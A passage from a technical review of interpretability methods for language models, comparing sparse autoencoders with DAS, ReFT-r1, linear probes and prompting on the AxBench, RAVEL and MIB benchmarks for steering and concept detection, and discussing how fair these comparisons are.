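|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
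| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Using the labelled examples to choose a feature removes most of the SAEs' deficit on detection. The task is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words, without using the language model, does about as well.

The steering results support only part of what RAVEL and MIB suggest about supervision. ReFT-r1 does more than three times as well as the SAEs, but the linear probe and the supervised steering vector do worse than the SAEs. The probe is one of the best detectors and one of the worst methods for steering, which is another case where reading a concept and changing it require different directions. DiffMean's lead over the SAEs is modest as well. It won 59% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and ReFT-r1 won 82%. (Those are the figures in the paper's table; its text gives 62% and 88%.)

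Wu and colleagues tuned the steering methods in the same way. For each method and concept, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one that did best on five instructions, and scored it on five others. However, the methods used different amounts of information. Choosing an SAE feature by its published label uses none of the 144 examples, though training the SAE took far more text and computation than training ReFT-r1 on one concept.

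The choice of concepts could help or hurt the SAEs. All 500 came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept has a feature that supposedly matches it. But a language model wrote those labels from texts that activate the feature, and a wrong label would make the SAE steer towards the wrong concept. For Gemma-2 2B, the SAEs were also trained on the base model, but the test used the chat version.

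AxBench does not include DAS. It also steers by moving a vector along a direction, often beyond any value that real text would produce, instead of copying a value from another input. A good score therefore shows that a direction is useful for control, but not that the model uses it to represent the concept.

### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that the SAEs did badly in AxBench because the test used the wrong features. Some features mostly respond to words in the input, while others mostly affect words in the output. In one of their examples, a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B is active on the word "primary", and turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Turning up a "hair" feature in layer 22 produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

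Their output score finds features of the second kind without any labelled data:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden vector into word scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most.
2. Run the model on a neutral text, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly.
3. Take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction and compute (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.
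4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without the intervention.

If one of the promoted tokens becomes the model's top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the output score is close to 0.8. Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
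| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered SAEs score about three times as high as the published ones, but only part of the increase comes from the filter. At layer 31, most of it appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the judge's scores are unstable. Either would be a problem for the benchmark, because the repeat without the filter nearly tripled the published score.

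The filtered scores also appear to average only over the features that passed, whereas the other methods' scores cover every concept. Suppose an SAE scores 0.8 on four concepts and 0.1 on six. Its average is 0.38, and dropping the six low scores raises it to 0.8 without improving steering on any concept. In a separate sample from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 on only the concepts whose SAE features passed the filter.

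The filter is still useful in practice, because a user can find out in advance which features are worth trying with only one run of the model per feature. It doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose only feature fails the test.

In a more recent defence of SAEs, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the published feature labels with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They preferred features that are often active in posts with a tag and rarely active in other posts, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma-2 9B with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several of the forums, but stayed below prompting.

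Most of the baseline scores in that comparison were copied from AxBench and are for different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with the old labels, so the tags are probably easier concepts for every method. We therefore can't conclude that SAEs have caught up with LoRA. The more convincing evidence is that the new labels closed most of the gap between SAEs and prompting on the same concepts, in the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears in the text.

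Jørgensen and Hansen also tested the output score and found that it made only a modest difference. Their results suggest that poor labels were a larger part of the problem than features that don't affect the output. (They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing one for each concept.)

A feature that matches a concept well may not be the best one for steering towards it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. It recommends also including features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the concept, because they often steer about as well.

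### SAE features as inputs to a probe

A probe might need fewer examples, or be less affected by errors in its training labels, if its inputs were already meaningful concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, which ranged in difficulty from recognising a basketball player's name to guessing whether a headline had been on the front page. Two of the researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also helped to build Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs used in the main tests, so they had no obvious reason to want the SAEs to fail.

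An SAE probe selects the 16 or 128 features whose averages differ most between the two classes and trains a logistic regression on them. The alternatives, which include ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, work directly on the hidden vector. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results.

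With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the researcher would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result would be slightly worse than if SAE probes were not an option. SAE probes also did not improve results on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When the training data contained wrong labels, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

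In eight tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, and the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression. Some of the probes' features were tied to details of the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues examined this in three tasks, and removing the less relevant features improved the result in two of them.

This comparison is more even than AxBench's. Every probe got the same labels and hidden vectors, and each method got ten settings to try. The SAE probes used only logistic regression, while the alternatives included five kinds of classifier, but SAE probes also lost the direct comparisons with logistic regression. The SAEs also had to be trained first, a step the other probes didn't need.

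The result concerns detection, so it doesn't show whether SAE features are good at isolating a concept in an intervention. It also doesn't rule out individual successes. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which deleting SAE features worked better than the alternatives for stopping a model from writing regular expressions when there was little labelled data.

### Predicting when a model will be right

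If DAS finds a feature that a model really uses to solve a task, that feature should help predict when the model will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) on five tasks, including indirect object identification and RAVEL's facts. They located the features on familiar inputs, then tried to predict whether the model's answers to unfamiliar ones were correct.

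In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The familiar questions use dollars, and an unfamiliar version uses the sign for lira. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question in lira, and we want to know whether to trust it. The method, called counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Record the feature that normally carries the result of the price comparison.
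2. Copy it into the model's runs on several familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Record how much probability the model now gives to "yes" in each run, and take the average.

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their average is 0.8. The feature can produce the answer by itself, so the model probably solved the lira question in its usual way. If the average is 0.3, the original "yes" must have come partly from something else, and the method predicts that answer is more likely to be wrong.

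Huang and colleagues compared methods based on causal features with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. The causal methods did about as well as confidence or slightly better on familiar inputs, and clearly better on unfamiliar ones, where counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC by 13.84% over the earlier methods.

All the methods could use the same kind of labelled familiar examples, but counterfactual simulation also needs a causal model of the task, a feature that someone has already located, and several extra runs for each prediction. Its advantage could come partly from this extra knowledge.

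This is still some of the best evidence that DAS features are useful outside the tests they were trained for. DAS trains a feature to change answers, not to predict mistakes, so a larger effect from an unused path wouldn't automatically improve the predictions. But the comparison is only with confidence and probes, so it doesn't show that SAE features would do worse.

### The same researchers built the method and the tests

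Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts developed DAS with two colleagues. They are also three of RAVEL's five authors, and they worked on AxBench with Jing Huang, the first author of RAVEL and of the study on predicting correct answers. Geiger is the second author of MIB. RAVEL introduced MDAS, which won its first comparison, and AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which steered better than every other single-direction method there.

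In a small field, the same people often build both the methods and the tests, and base both on their idea of what a good explanation should do. This doesn't mean that anyone did anything wrong, but they may know how to tune their own method better than other people's, and they are less likely to notice if the test favours it.

MIB's private test set keeps outside teams from tuning their entries to the test questions. It is less of a safeguard against tuning by the benchmark's developers, who wrote the questions. The scoring rule is a larger concern because DAS trains on almost the same quantity that the variable track measures, and keeping the test set private doesn't change that.

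Outside submissions could help more, because SAE researchers can enter the best version of their own method. In the 2025 competition, however, the only team in the variable track entered two extensions of DAS, so the track's SAE scores are still those that Mueller and colleagues produced with ready-made dictionaries.

Independent repeats are more reassuring. Muratore and Mathis got strong results when they ran DAS on MIB's tasks. So did Chang and colleagues, though they also found a variable on which PCA directions beat DAS. *SAEBench*, whose developers mostly work on SAEs, reports that a close relative of MDAS scored well above ordinary SAEs. Makelov and colleagues, who criticise DAS, also found that SAEs fell short of a supervised dictionary.

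These benchmarks' developers do not always favour supervised methods. Aaron Mueller, MIB's first author, also co-wrote *SAEs Are Good for Steering* with two others.

### Small models from 2024 and earlier

| Comparison | Largest model whose internal features it tests |
|---|---|
| RAVEL, first comparison | Llama2-7B |
| MIB | Llama-3.1 8B |
| *SAEBench*'s version of RAVEL | Gemma-2 2B |
| AxBench and both replies | Gemma-2 9B |
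| SAE probes | Gemma-2 9B |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than about nine billion parameters. One reason is that researchers need a ready-made SAE. Wu and colleagues explain that 9B was the largest model they could use because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 have no public list of feature labels.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured inflated DAS effects in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they did not compare DAS with SAEs. Toker and colleagues explained GPT-4o's answers with methods that don't need its hidden vectors. Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and steered it towards talking about the Golden Gate Bridge, but that work predates AxBench and doesn't use RAVEL or MIB.

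AxBench offers limited evidence on how model size affects the gaps between methods. Between Gemma-2 2B and 9B, the average steering score rose from 0.71 to 1.07 for prompting, fell from 0.57 to 0.52 for ReFT-r1, and stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17 for SAEs. Larger models follow written instructions better, so prompting's lead may keep growing with model size. But two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, and they are even weaker evidence on whether DAS would keep its lead over SAEs in a model many times larger.
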